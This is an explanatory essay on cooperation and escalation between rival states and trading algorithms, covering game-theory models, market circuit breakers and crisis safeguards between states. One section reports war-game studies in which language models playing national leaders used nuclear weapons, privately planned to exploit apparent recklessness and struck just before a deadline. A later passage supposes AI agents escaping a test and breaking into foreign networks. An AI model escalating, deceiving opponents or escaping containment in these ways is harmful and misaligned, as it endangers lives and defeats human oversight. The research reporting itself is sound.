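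Charles Lipson's *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984) argues that states cooperate more over trade than over security, although both can be prisoner's dilemmas, because betrayal does more immediate and serious harm in security. A state therefore also risks more there if it monitors its rival badly. If a trading partner secretly subsidises its steelmakers, a government loses some exports until it finds out, but it has to discover a rival's secret preparations for an attack before the attack comes.

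Some military rivalry resembles trade in this respect. When one state's hackers steal documents from another, the victim survives and can do the same in return. Ships and aircraft that harass each other at sea also meet again. The evidence from pricing algorithms is most relevant to cases like these.

### When one strike could end the contest

To include the risk of a decisive attack, suppose that cheating now means striking first. The strike still brings 5 in the year it happens. With probability q it also removes the rival, and the survivor then gets 4 a year, more than it would get by coexisting peacefully. If the strike fails, both states get 1 a year, as before.

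A state that strikes can therefore expect 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q, in each later year. Holding back is worth 3 / (1 − d), and striking is worth 5 + d(1 + 3q) / (1 − d). Holding back is worth at least as much as striking only if d is at least 2 / (4 − 3q).

| Chance that a strike removes the rival (q) | Discount factor needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.91 |
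| 2/3 or more | No discount factor is high enough |

Once q reaches two thirds, a state that strikes expects at least the 3 a year it would get by holding back, so even unlimited patience doesn't make cooperation easier. More patience always helps the two fuel stations cooperate, since their q is close to zero, but for states it can stop helping where the harm is greatest.

The ability to retaliate can restore cooperation. Suppose the attacked state could strike back from hidden submarines, leaving the winner with only 1 a year instead of 4. Winning then brings no lasting gain, and the threshold returns to one half for any q. Nuclear-armed rivals may therefore find it easier to avoid a first strike than the table suggests.

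The same calculation illustrates the security dilemma. If one state builds missile defences that would leave the winner with 2.5 a year instead of 1, and q is 0.5, the minimum discount factor at which that state will hold back rises from 0.5 to about 0.62. It may have built the defences only to protect itself, but they make its first strike more profitable and give its rival more reason to fear one. An AI system that could find submarines would have a similar effect, even if its owner never used it for an attack.

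### Deals that both sides want and cannot make

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always a deal that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why states sometimes fail to reach one. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each would lose 20 by fighting, and State A would win 60% of the time. A expects 60 − 20 = 40 from war and B expects 40 − 20 = 20. Any deal that gives A between 40 and 80, and B the rest, is better for both than war.

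One of Fearon's explanations is private information. If A believes that its secret weapons give it a 90% chance of winning, it won't accept less than 70. If B believes its own chance is 60%, it won't accept less than 40. Together they want 110, but there is only 100 to divide. Each could correct the other's mistake by showing what its weapons can do, but that would help the other defend against them. Each also has a reason to exaggerate. Sellers have secrets too, such as their costs, but a seller can see a rival's price without having to trust the rival's claims.

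Fearon's other main explanation is that states can't bind themselves to keep a promise once their power has grown. Suppose A and B are cooperating, and from next year B will have a 0.7 probability of removing A if it tries. B can sincerely promise not to try, but the formula above implies that keeping the promise wouldn't be worthwhile for B, however patient it was.

If A has only a 0.3 probability of removing B today, and its discount factor is 0.9, striking now is worth about 22. Waiting for B to strike next year is worth about 5, if A gets nothing in the year of the strike and nothing after being removed. Cooperating forever would have been worth 30. So A might start a war that leaves both sides worse off than if B could have committed not to strike. This doesn't happen between the fuel stations, because a station that expects its neighbour to grow can't gain much by cutting prices first.

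In a long dispute over relative gains, realists, who stress competition between states, argue that governments care about who gains more from a deal as well as what they gain themselves. Like the pricing agents described earlier, states with the payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0 stop cooperating if each cares only about its lead. The threshold is (2 + 3w) / (4 + w), where w is again the weight that each side puts on its rival's losses. It is 0.78 when w is 0.5 and 1 when w is 1.

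Robert Powell's 1991 model offers a way to settle part of the dispute. In it, states care only about their own payoffs, but a larger gain for one side can make war more attractive to it. A government can therefore mostly ignore its rival's gains unless war might be worthwhile. On this view, w depends on the prospect of war and isn't a fixed feature of how governments think. It should be small between Canada and the United States, and larger between states that each fear a first strike.

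In *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, Jervis describes in similar terms the disagreement between realists and neoliberals, who expect more from international institutions. He argues that the two schools roughly agree on how much conflict there is but disagree on whether states that only want security could avoid more of it. Better information and inspections would help if such states could avoid more conflict, but if the conflict is real, as when q is above two thirds, better information would confirm each state's fears.

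### False alarms

In the examples so far, a state knows when its rival has cheated. Often, though, it has only a sign that might be wrong. Suppose that both states can hear an alarm, which sounds in 10% of the years when both keep their promise and in 90% of the years when one of them cheats.

If the states ignore alarms, each gains by cheating. Answering the first alarm with permanent hostility deters cheating, but a false alarm will then end the cooperation after about ten years on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation is then worth about 2.05 a year instead of 3. The states do better if they answer each alarm with two years of hostility and then resume cooperating, which is worth about 2.7 a year. One year of hostility would be too short to deter cheating.

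Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how a cartel could police itself in this way. Its members see the market price but not each other's output, so they can't tell whether a low price comes from cheating or weak demand. When the price falls below a certain level, they all start a temporary price war. Each member can work out that the others probably didn't cheat, because cheating is unprofitable under this rule. But if they excused low prices for that reason, cheating would become safe. The speculators in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulated market learned a similar price trigger.

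The method fails if the alarm doesn't distinguish cheating from honesty well enough. With these payoffs, the alarm has to be more than twice as likely after cheating as after honesty. If it sounds in 40% of honest years and 60% of dishonest ones, no length of hostility will deter cheating.

A needless price war costs sellers some profit and benefits their customers, but a needless period of hostility between states might include a first strike that ends the rivalry. A rule of retaliating after every alarm could have been disastrous during the Soviet false alarm of 1983, but a rival that knows alarms will be forgiven can cheat with less risk.

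Cooperation is also easier to sustain when players can tell who cheated. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that patient players can sustain cooperation despite noisy signals if cheating by one player looks different from cheating by any other. They can then punish the likely cheat and reward the rest, without a price war that hurts everyone. States can tell whose army is massing on a border, but they may not be able to tell who launched a cyberattack. They then have to choose between punishing nobody and punishing a state that may be innocent.

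### When quick replies make cooperation harder

Quick replies help sellers to cooperate when they can see each other's prices. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, showed that when players see everything, becoming more patient, acting more often and getting information sooner all help cooperation equally. When they see only noisy signals, more patience still helps, but acting more often or getting information sooner makes cooperation harder if the players are already patient.

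For example, suppose a sensor measures a rival's activity every day. The readings vary randomly with a standard deviation of about 5, and cheating adds 1 to each. Over 100 days, cheating adds 100 to the total, while random variation typically moves it up or down by about 50. A rule that punishes any total more than 50 above normal catches 84% of cheats and wrongly punishes 16% of honest rivals.

Now suppose the state decides every day whether to punish. A day's cheating brings only a hundredth of the gain, so a much weaker daily rule can deter it. The state only needs to punish readings more than about 11.6 above normal, which occur on 1.0% of honest days and 1.7% of dishonest ones. But it makes 100 such decisions, so an honest rival will suffer at least one wrongful punishment in 64% of 100-day periods instead of 16%.

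The state would do better to wait 100 days, but committing to that is hard when readings arrive daily. If the readings' total is low after 60 days, the rival can cheat for the remaining 40 with little risk. If the total is high, each side may rely on the other to hold back. Both sides can foresee this, so the 100-day rule fails.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, found that cooperation can disappear altogether when rivals have noisy information and can change their behavior quickly. In their model, two firms choose how much to produce and see only a noisy price that depends on their combined output. In a numerical example, a perfect cartel would raise profits by 12.5%, but the firms can gain at most 1.5% if they can change their output 100 times a year, and nothing if they can change it continuously.

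A real example is the cartel that fixed the price of lysine, an amino acid that farmers add to animal feed. Its members agreed on a target price, but the price still fell. At a dinner in Chicago, the others blamed the American company Archer Daniels Midland, whose executive replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". The cartel then had a trade association collect each company's output every month, and companies that had sold too much had to buy lysine from those that had sold too little. The new system was slower, but it showed who had cheated.

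In the model by Abreu and colleagues, quick replies can still support limited cooperation if the signals are sudden bad news, such as an accident that is more likely when someone cheats, rather than gradual changes. This suggests that a ban on nuclear tests should be easier to sustain than a limit on AI research. Seismometers detect a large underground explosion within minutes and locate it, while extra research would show up only as a gradual change in things like electricity use and hiring.

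There is a little laboratory evidence on speed. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, had people play a repeated market game with noisy prices and varied how long they had to wait before changing output. Faster replies did not help them collude, though they would with clear information. The German fuel stations saw exact prices, so their quick reactions could support high margins. Military systems that react quickly to ambiguous radar or network data would be closer to the noisy case, where a delay known to both sides might support cooperation better than speed would.

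### Language models in simulated crises

Theories of this kind leave open how AI systems would behave as rival states. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of fictional nations that could negotiate, trade, arm themselves and attack. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a clear pattern, and some built up arms. In rare cases, models used nuclear weapons. The models tested are now several generations old.

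The most detailed recent study is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose what it actually did. Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's cities. Territory shifted after each turn, and a large enough lead won the game.

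At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and in 76% the crisis reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Behaviour changed when the scenario had a deadline. The wins in the table are for games against the other two models.

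| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% |

GPT-5.2 usually held back in games without a deadline, and its opponents took advantage, but it used nuclear weapons in every game that had one. In one game that would end at turn 20, it spent 18 turns mostly doing no more than it had announced, then ordered several nuclear strikes at turn 19. This fits the theory that restraint breaks down when players know which round is the last. However, the deadlines came with different stories, such as an imminent nuclear attack or the overthrow of the government, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories.

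The only game without nuclear use was GPT-5.2 against itself. Over 40 turns, neither side went beyond saying it was considering nuclear weapons, although one was slowly losing territory. Copies of the same model had also often done well together in the pricing experiments. But when Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use at turn 4 and was over by turn 7, so playing a copy does not guarantee restraint. Each model played itself only once.

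Payne also included noise, giving each action at the nuclear level a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. Both times GPT-5.2 launched an all-out nuclear attack, it had chosen a slightly or much less extreme action, which an accident then escalated. A model could have explained the mistake in its next public statement, but in some of their private notes, the models planned to benefit from looking reckless instead.

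### Why the simulated leaders never conceded

The games can't show whether AI systems would cooperate when cooperation benefits both sides, because the rules didn't reward it. Territory moved towards whichever side had escalated more, in proportion to the gap, and every gain for one side was an equal loss for the other. Neither side gained anything if both held back, and conceding could only lose territory. In the earlier terms, w was 1, and even perfectly patient players have no reason to cooperate in such a contest.

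The rules also rewarded nuclear use. A threat against the enemy's cities moved little territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, after which such threats had their full effect. The models were shown the change in territory each turn, so they may have inferred this. Nuclear strikes weakened both sides' forces, but the rules set no penalty for the deaths, and a state that won by using nuclear weapons still counted as the winner. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides launched all-out attacks in the same turn.

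Some of the prompts also encouraged striking first. One told the players that whichever side struck first would probably survive and that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. This implies that q is close to 1, which makes striking the better choice under the formula.

Payne answers a related objection, that the Cold War setting dictated the results, by pointing out that the three models behaved very differently in it. This is a fair defence of his comparisons between models, but not of the finding that none of them ever conceded, because all three played under the same scoring. He also notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

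Human players might not have done the same in a similar game. In an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, national-security experts and language models played through a crisis between the United States and China, and the models were often more aggressive. Comparing people and models in the same scenario is the right kind of check, though the models in that study are also old.

### Asking for one decision at a time

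*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) avoids Payne's scoring problem because it has no score. Experts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them crises that could escalate. The researchers put different real states in the role of decision-maker and gave every version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, a model could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

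The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of nuclear use of any model, at 1.9%, and also the highest rate of no escalation, at 58%. These results look very different from Payne's finding of nuclear use in 95% of games.

Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so each contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. The rest of the difference probably comes from the scoring, the prompts and opponents who fought back. A low rate per decision is therefore only moderately reassuring if the same system will advise a government throughout a long crisis.

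The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, although only the order of the options changed. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when the state was North Korea, so results from invented countries may not carry over to real ones. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt added that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike. Even a rival that had studied such a system would struggle to predict it, and a threat that depends on the wording of a prompt is a poor basis for deterrence.

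Jensen and colleagues did not design their test to reproduce how governments would use these models. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to summarise a crisis or draft options than to order their use. The test also asks each question separately, with no rival that remembers the answer and responds to it, so it can't show whether repeated dealings would lead to restraint.

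*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) takes another approach to realism. It simulates a dispute over Greenland and compares the models' moves with what governments did in real territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015. Those disputes all ended peacefully or short of nuclear weapons use, so they are a poor guide to how a model should behave in the most important case, a crisis that leads to nuclear war.

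Researchers could test whether AI delegates would cooperate as pricing agents do by having them play this chapter's first game of international politics, in which restraint gives each side 3 a year, and raising q until they strike. Rational players with a discount factor of 0.8 should start striking when q reaches about 0.5. Agents that strike at a much lower q would be more dangerous than the theory predicts, and agents that never strike might be relying on a habit from training that a different prompt could remove. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes similar experiments, in which language models play games built on theories of international relations and can send each other public messages. It examines how the agents use those messages to set up informal rules, and does not claim that they behave as states would.

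## What stops a market crash, and do rival states have anything like it?

Rivals who all want to avoid a disaster can still cause one by accident, so it matters what happens after automated systems go wrong. Markets have backstops, which are rules or institutions that halt, limit or reverse the damage. Regulators and exchanges added most of them after crashes, and several have since failed. States have a few rough substitutes.

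### The five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, the E-mini's price stopped falling when the Chicago exchange paused trading in it. The exchange's software checked whether filling the waiting stop-loss orders would push the price outside a set range. At 2:45:28 the check showed that it would, so the exchange matched no orders for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, as the Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains.

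Five seconds is a long time for programs that react in milliseconds. During the pause, programs that sold whenever the price fell had no new price to react to, so the feedback loop stopped, and buyers had time to place new orders. The CFTC and SEC staffs thought the pause also let algorithms reset their parameters. The pause worked by bringing back buyers. The original seller, a mutual fund's program, kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

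CME Group, which runs the exchange, argued that share prices kept falling because the stock market had no such pause. CME Group had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports its argument. The price might have recovered soon without the pause, since no news justified so deep a fall, and one success doesn't show how often a pause would work.

Share trading had some brakes, but they differed between exchanges. After a large price move, the New York Stock Exchange temporarily switched a share from automatic to manual trading to give buyers time to appear. Schapiro (2010), in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, told a Senate subcommittee that people disagreed about the effect. Some thought the switch attracted buyers, while others thought it sent sell orders to exchanges still trading at full speed.

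### Price bands and market-wide halts

US exchanges have had a rule for halting the whole market since 1988, after the Brady task force recommended one. It did not halt trading on 6 May 2010, because the Dow fell at most 9.16% and the lowest threshold was 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered a halt so late in the day, because the rule at the time required a 20% fall after 2:30 p.m.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any share in the S&P 500 that moved 10% within five minutes. Such a pause starts only after the bad trades, so in 2013 the exchanges began to replace it with price bands. For most large shares, the band runs from 5% below to 5% above the average price of the last five minutes. If that average is $50, nobody can trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

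The bands would have prevented the one-cent trades of 2010. But they move with the price, so a share can still fall a long way in steps. On 24 August 2015, a day of heavy selling, they caused nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Market makers who could not see current prices for the shares inside a fund struggled to price the fund, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

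Under the current market-wide rule, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 halts all US share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, but on one, 16 March, the index still closed 12% lower. Investors had real reasons to sell as the pandemic spread, and a pause gives people time to think but doesn't remove those reasons.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

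A badly designed halt can encourage selling. On 4 January 2016, Chinese exchanges introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. The index fell through both thresholds that afternoon and again on 7 January, when it reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed from the 15-minute halt. The market had traded for only about a quarter of an hour that day. Regulators withdrew the rule that evening.

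Suppose an investor wants to sell a share by tomorrow. Trading has just resumed after the 5% halt, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that the market will close early. If it does, she expects to get 5% less for the share tomorrow. Waiting therefore costs her 2.5% on average, so she is willing to sell now for up to 2.5% less. If many investors reason like this, their sales cause the closure they fear. Economists call this the magnet effect. It was probably strong in China because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, whereas the first two US thresholds are six points apart.

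But prices were also falling because China's currency was weakening and a temporary ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The index fell by about another 5% on 11 January, when no circuit breaker was in force. The rule probably sped up the falls of 4 and 7 January, but it did not cause the whole decline.

### Cancelling trades

A halt does not help someone who has already sold at a terrible price. After trading closed on 6 May 2010, exchange officials agreed to cancel trades that were at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. prices.

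The exchanges' cutoff for cancelling trades was arbitrary. If a share had cost $50 at 2:40, they cancelled a sale at $19 but let a sale at $21 stand, and that seller lost $29 a share. Cancellation can also hurt traders whose buying helped to end the crash. Suppose a firm bought 1,000 of these shares at $19 and resold them at $45 a few minutes later, expecting to make $26,000. The exchanges then cancelled the purchase but not the resale, so the firm had sold shares it did not own. If it had to buy them at $50, it lost $5,000. A firm that fears this may not buy in the next crash. The CFTC and SEC staffs found that uncertainty about cancellations affected traders' willingness to supply liquidity.

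In September 2010 the SEC approved clearer standards for canceling trades. In events involving more than 20 securities, the exchanges would cancel trades priced at least 30% away from a reference price, so traders could know in advance roughly which trades would stand.

### Knight Capital

A software failure at Knight Capital tested the new standard on 1 August 2012. The firm had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had an old program, and a signal meant for the new software activated it. The old program no longer counted the orders it had filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it made over four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

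The exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the shares, because the others had not moved by 30%. Knight had to bear the losses on the rest, and a group of investors rescued it within days. Letting those trades stand was good for the market, because whoever bought from Knight could rely on the trade and other firms learned that they would have to pay for their own software errors.

A better safeguard would have stopped the orders before they reached the exchange. Since 2011 an SEC rule has required brokers to check orders automatically against limits they set. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to the system sending the orders. In 2013 the SEC fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the rule.

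Knight also had no quick way to shut the system down. Its staff tried to repair the system while it was trading, and made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. Exchanges and trading firms have since added kill switches, which cancel all of a firm's orders and block new ones. European rules have required trading firms to have one since 2018. A kill switch works only after someone notices the problem and uses it, unless the firm has set a loss at which it triggers automatically.

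### Clearing houses and central banks

Some safeguards keep one trader's losses from ruining others. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller in every trade, so each deals only with the clearing house. It takes a deposit, called margin, from both sides and demands more from whichever side the price moves against. If a trader can't pay, the clearing house covers the loss from that trader's deposit, then from its own money and a fund its members have paid into.

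A clearing house's default fund can cost careful members money when another member defaults. In September 2018 the Norwegian power trader Einar Aas defaulted at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm, and the other members lost about €107 million. Margin calls can also worsen a crash, because traders who need cash quickly have to sell.

In September 2022, falling bond prices forced British pension funds to sell bonds, which pushed prices down further. Many funds had borrowed to buy government bonds. When prices dropped after the government announced large tax cuts, the funds had to provide more collateral and sold bonds to raise the cash. On 28 September the Bank of England offered to buy up to £65 billion of bonds. It bought £19.3 billion in just over two weeks, while the funds raised cash in other ways. A central bank can do this because it creates the money it spends, so nothing forces it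 to sell. However, funds may take more risk if they expect a rescue.

### Crypto markets on 10 October 2025

Crypto exchanges have no market-wide halt, no common rule for cancelling trades and no central bank to support them. After President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods on 10 October 2025, Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to below $105,000, or roughly 14%. A fall that large in US shares would have triggered two halts. Many smaller tokens lost more than half their value within minutes.

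Traders on these exchanges often hold positions worth many times their own money. Someone who puts up $100 to hold $1,000 of bitcoin loses the whole $100 if the price falls 10%, so the exchange's software sells the position just before that point. These sales lower the price, which triggers more sales. CoinGlass, a data company, counted more than $19 billion of forcibly closed positions within 24 hours, held by about 1.6 million traders.

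Some exchanges then had losing positions that they could not sell at any reasonable price, so they used auto-deleveraging, a last resort in which the exchange closes the positions of winning traders. This protects the exchange, but it can harm a market maker who owns $1 million of a token and has bet the same amount on a fall in its price. If the exchange closes the bet, the market maker is left with a $1 million holding in a falling market and has a strong reason to sell it.

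On Binance, the largest exchange, USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents while trading close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued customers' collateral at the price on its own exchange, so it closed the positions of people who would have been safe on another exchange. It later paid about $283 million in compensation, though it said the token had slipped only after the worst of the wider fall.

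The comparison with shares is rough, because crypto prices swing more on ordinary days and crypto traders borrow more. No large exchange failed, and bitcoin recovered part of its loss within a day. But traders whose positions the exchanges had closed did not benefit from the recovery, and most could not undo the sales.

### Why states can't copy these rules

All of these backstops depend on somebody with authority over the traders. An exchange runs the computer that matches every order, so it can stop both sides at the same instant, and neither side gains from the pause. Companies that let AI systems act for them are also subject to courts and regulators, including competition authorities.

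Johnson (2020) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* that rival states have nobody above them to enforce fail-safes. He worries most about cyberspace, missile defence and anti-satellite weapons, where attackers have the advantage and rules are loose. As in Velez-Green's cyber scenario, a state that paused first would be open to attack. Johnson adds that an AI system built to seek every advantage might mistake an attempt to calm things down for preparation to attack.

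Reversal is harder still. An exchange can cancel a trade by changing a record of who owns what, but states can't undo deaths in a war. In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. Such compensation is usually the closest states come to reversal. Cyberattacks are a partial exception, since a victim with good backups can restore its data.

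| | In markets | Between states |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Trading halts, kill switches | Hotline calls, ceasefires |
| Limiting | Price bands, order checks, clearing houses | Incident agreements, human approval |
| Reversing | Cancelled trades | Returned territory or prisoners, compensation |

The safeguards against market crashes mostly work automatically or by order of an exchange or regulator, while similar safeguards between states work only if both governments choose to use them, often when they trust each other least.

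### Hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, Washington had taken about twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from Moscow. The two governments used the hotline repeatedly during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When American aircraft flew towards a US ship that had come under attack, President Johnson told Moscow what the aircraft were doing so that Soviet forces nearby would not misread the flight.

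The record between the United States and China is worse, because China has cut off contact to show displeasure. In August 2022 it cancelled several kinds of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. This makes contact between the two countries a weaker safeguard than a trading halt, which no single trader can switch off.

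Contact has since improved. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that officials from the two countries met in early November to discuss crisis communication, and that their navies held talks on unsafe encounters later that month. The two militaries are also working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, but progress has been slow because US officials disagree about it.

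Even a working hotline is slow, because people have to notice a problem, agree on a message, and translate it. That was quick enough for aircraft in 1967, but two automated cyber defences could exchange thousands of attacks before anyone sent a message. A message might still prevent further escalation when governments decide how to respond.

### Incidents at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other and sometimes collided. In 1972 the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required ships to keep clear of each other, to signal what they were about to do, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side. Officers from both navies met every year to go through complaints.

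Dangerous encounters became less common, and the agreement survived the hostility of the early 1980s. But it could not settle disputes about where ships could sail. In February 1988, Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed.

The navies met most of the conditions that help pricing algorithms cooperate. The rules also worked like price bands, because they kept encounters within limits before anything went badly wrong.

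In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model. It would give states a forum to share information about the machine-learning military systems they deploy, and could build on existing US-China talks about incidents at sea. He also points to a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which sixty countries have endorsed.

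His proposal would suit drone ships and aircraft best. Officers can see and photograph a near collision, but they can't see whether the other side's software caused it, and a state that shared details of its software might expose flaws in it. So a first agreement could cover only behaviour, such as how close an uncrewed ship may come to a crewed one.

### The US–China channel on AI incidents

In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on AI risks. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, neither of which defines an incident.

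The US and China have started their AI dialogue, but the warning channel may not be working yet. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. By early December, neither government seemed to have announced that it was working.

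A safety channel between the two governments also depends on each one learning about incidents at home. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that bills to require this have stalled. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September does not require such reports either. The Chinese government has wide powers over technology companies, but several agencies share the work and no single body specialises in AI safety. Either government might therefore learn of an incident too late to warn the other.

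If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese networks, a quick call explaining what happened could stop China from treating the break-in as an attack by the US government. But a government that had ordered the attack would give the same explanation, so the call would need evidence behind it, such as records of what the agents did and proof that the company had shut them down. Agreeing in advance on what evidence to share would probably be more useful than having a hotline.

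### Human approval as a circuit breaker

Besides Stanislav Petrov in 1983, writers most often cite the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban missile crisis. Leys recounts in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* that American ships dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow for two days and thought the Americans were trying to kill them. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, which its officers could fire without asking the Kremlin. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to consent, and under Soviet procedure that stopped the launch. The story depends on recollections that became public decades later and differ on how close the officers came to firing.

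Cases in which one person prevented a disaster are memorable, but people also approve mistakes. The advanced combat system on the Vincennes correctly recorded the Iranian airliner as climbing, but the crew, under stress, reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain gave the order to fire.

Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and her colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. A person who approves whatever the machine recommends is a weak circuit breaker. A reliable machine may make this worse, because its operator sees few errors to learn from.

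In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. In November 2026 Bessent said that Trump and Xi had gone further and agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

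A promise to require human approval would be difficult to check even with goodwill, since an officer who studies a target for ten minutes and one who presses a button after two seconds both count as giving it. It would be easier to observe whether a state kept a promise about its drones' behaviour. Drones have no crew to protect, so two states could agree that their drones will not fire first and will withdraw after taking a hit. If one state cheated, the other would lose some equipment but no people, and both governments would have time to find out what had happened.

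### Slow weapons, distance and political choice

States may need fewer artificial brakes than markets because some features of war already slow escalation. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. A government whose submarines could still retaliate after an attack gains almost nothing by responding in one minute instead of twenty, and waiting gives it time to check for a false alarm. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is that it could strike back after an attack, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. He adds that militaries want weapons that work, that leaders want to keep control of escalation, and that faster detection could give leaders more time to decide.

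Distance also helps. Rival states have time to reconsider when their fleets are on opposite sides of an ocean, but not when their drone swarms are a few hundred metres apart.

Leaders can also decide not to escalate. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed, killing nobody. The two countries have hotlines and an agreement to notify each other of planned ballistic missile tests, but neither prevented the accident or got Pakistan a timely explanation. India admitted the accident only two days later. Pakistan complained that India had not warned it, but did not retaliate. The missile did little damage and came outside a crisis, though, and Pakistan's leaders might have retaliated if it had hit a city during one.

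These brakes are weakest in the fastest kinds of conflict. Cyberattacks cross an ocean in a fraction of a second, and in a short-range battle the side that waits may lose its equipment. Johnson also warns that nuclear states that fear an enemy fighting at machine speed may be tempted to automate their retaliation, especially those least sure they could strike back. Automation would remove the delay that makes slow missiles less dangerous.

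A brief exchange between machines could also lead to a slower war. Suppose two countries' automated cyber defences attack each other for a few minutes, and one damages a network that the other country uses to command its nuclear weapons. The victim could read this as preparation for a first strike. Its leaders would have time to ask what had happened, but they would need the rival to respond with evidence they believed.
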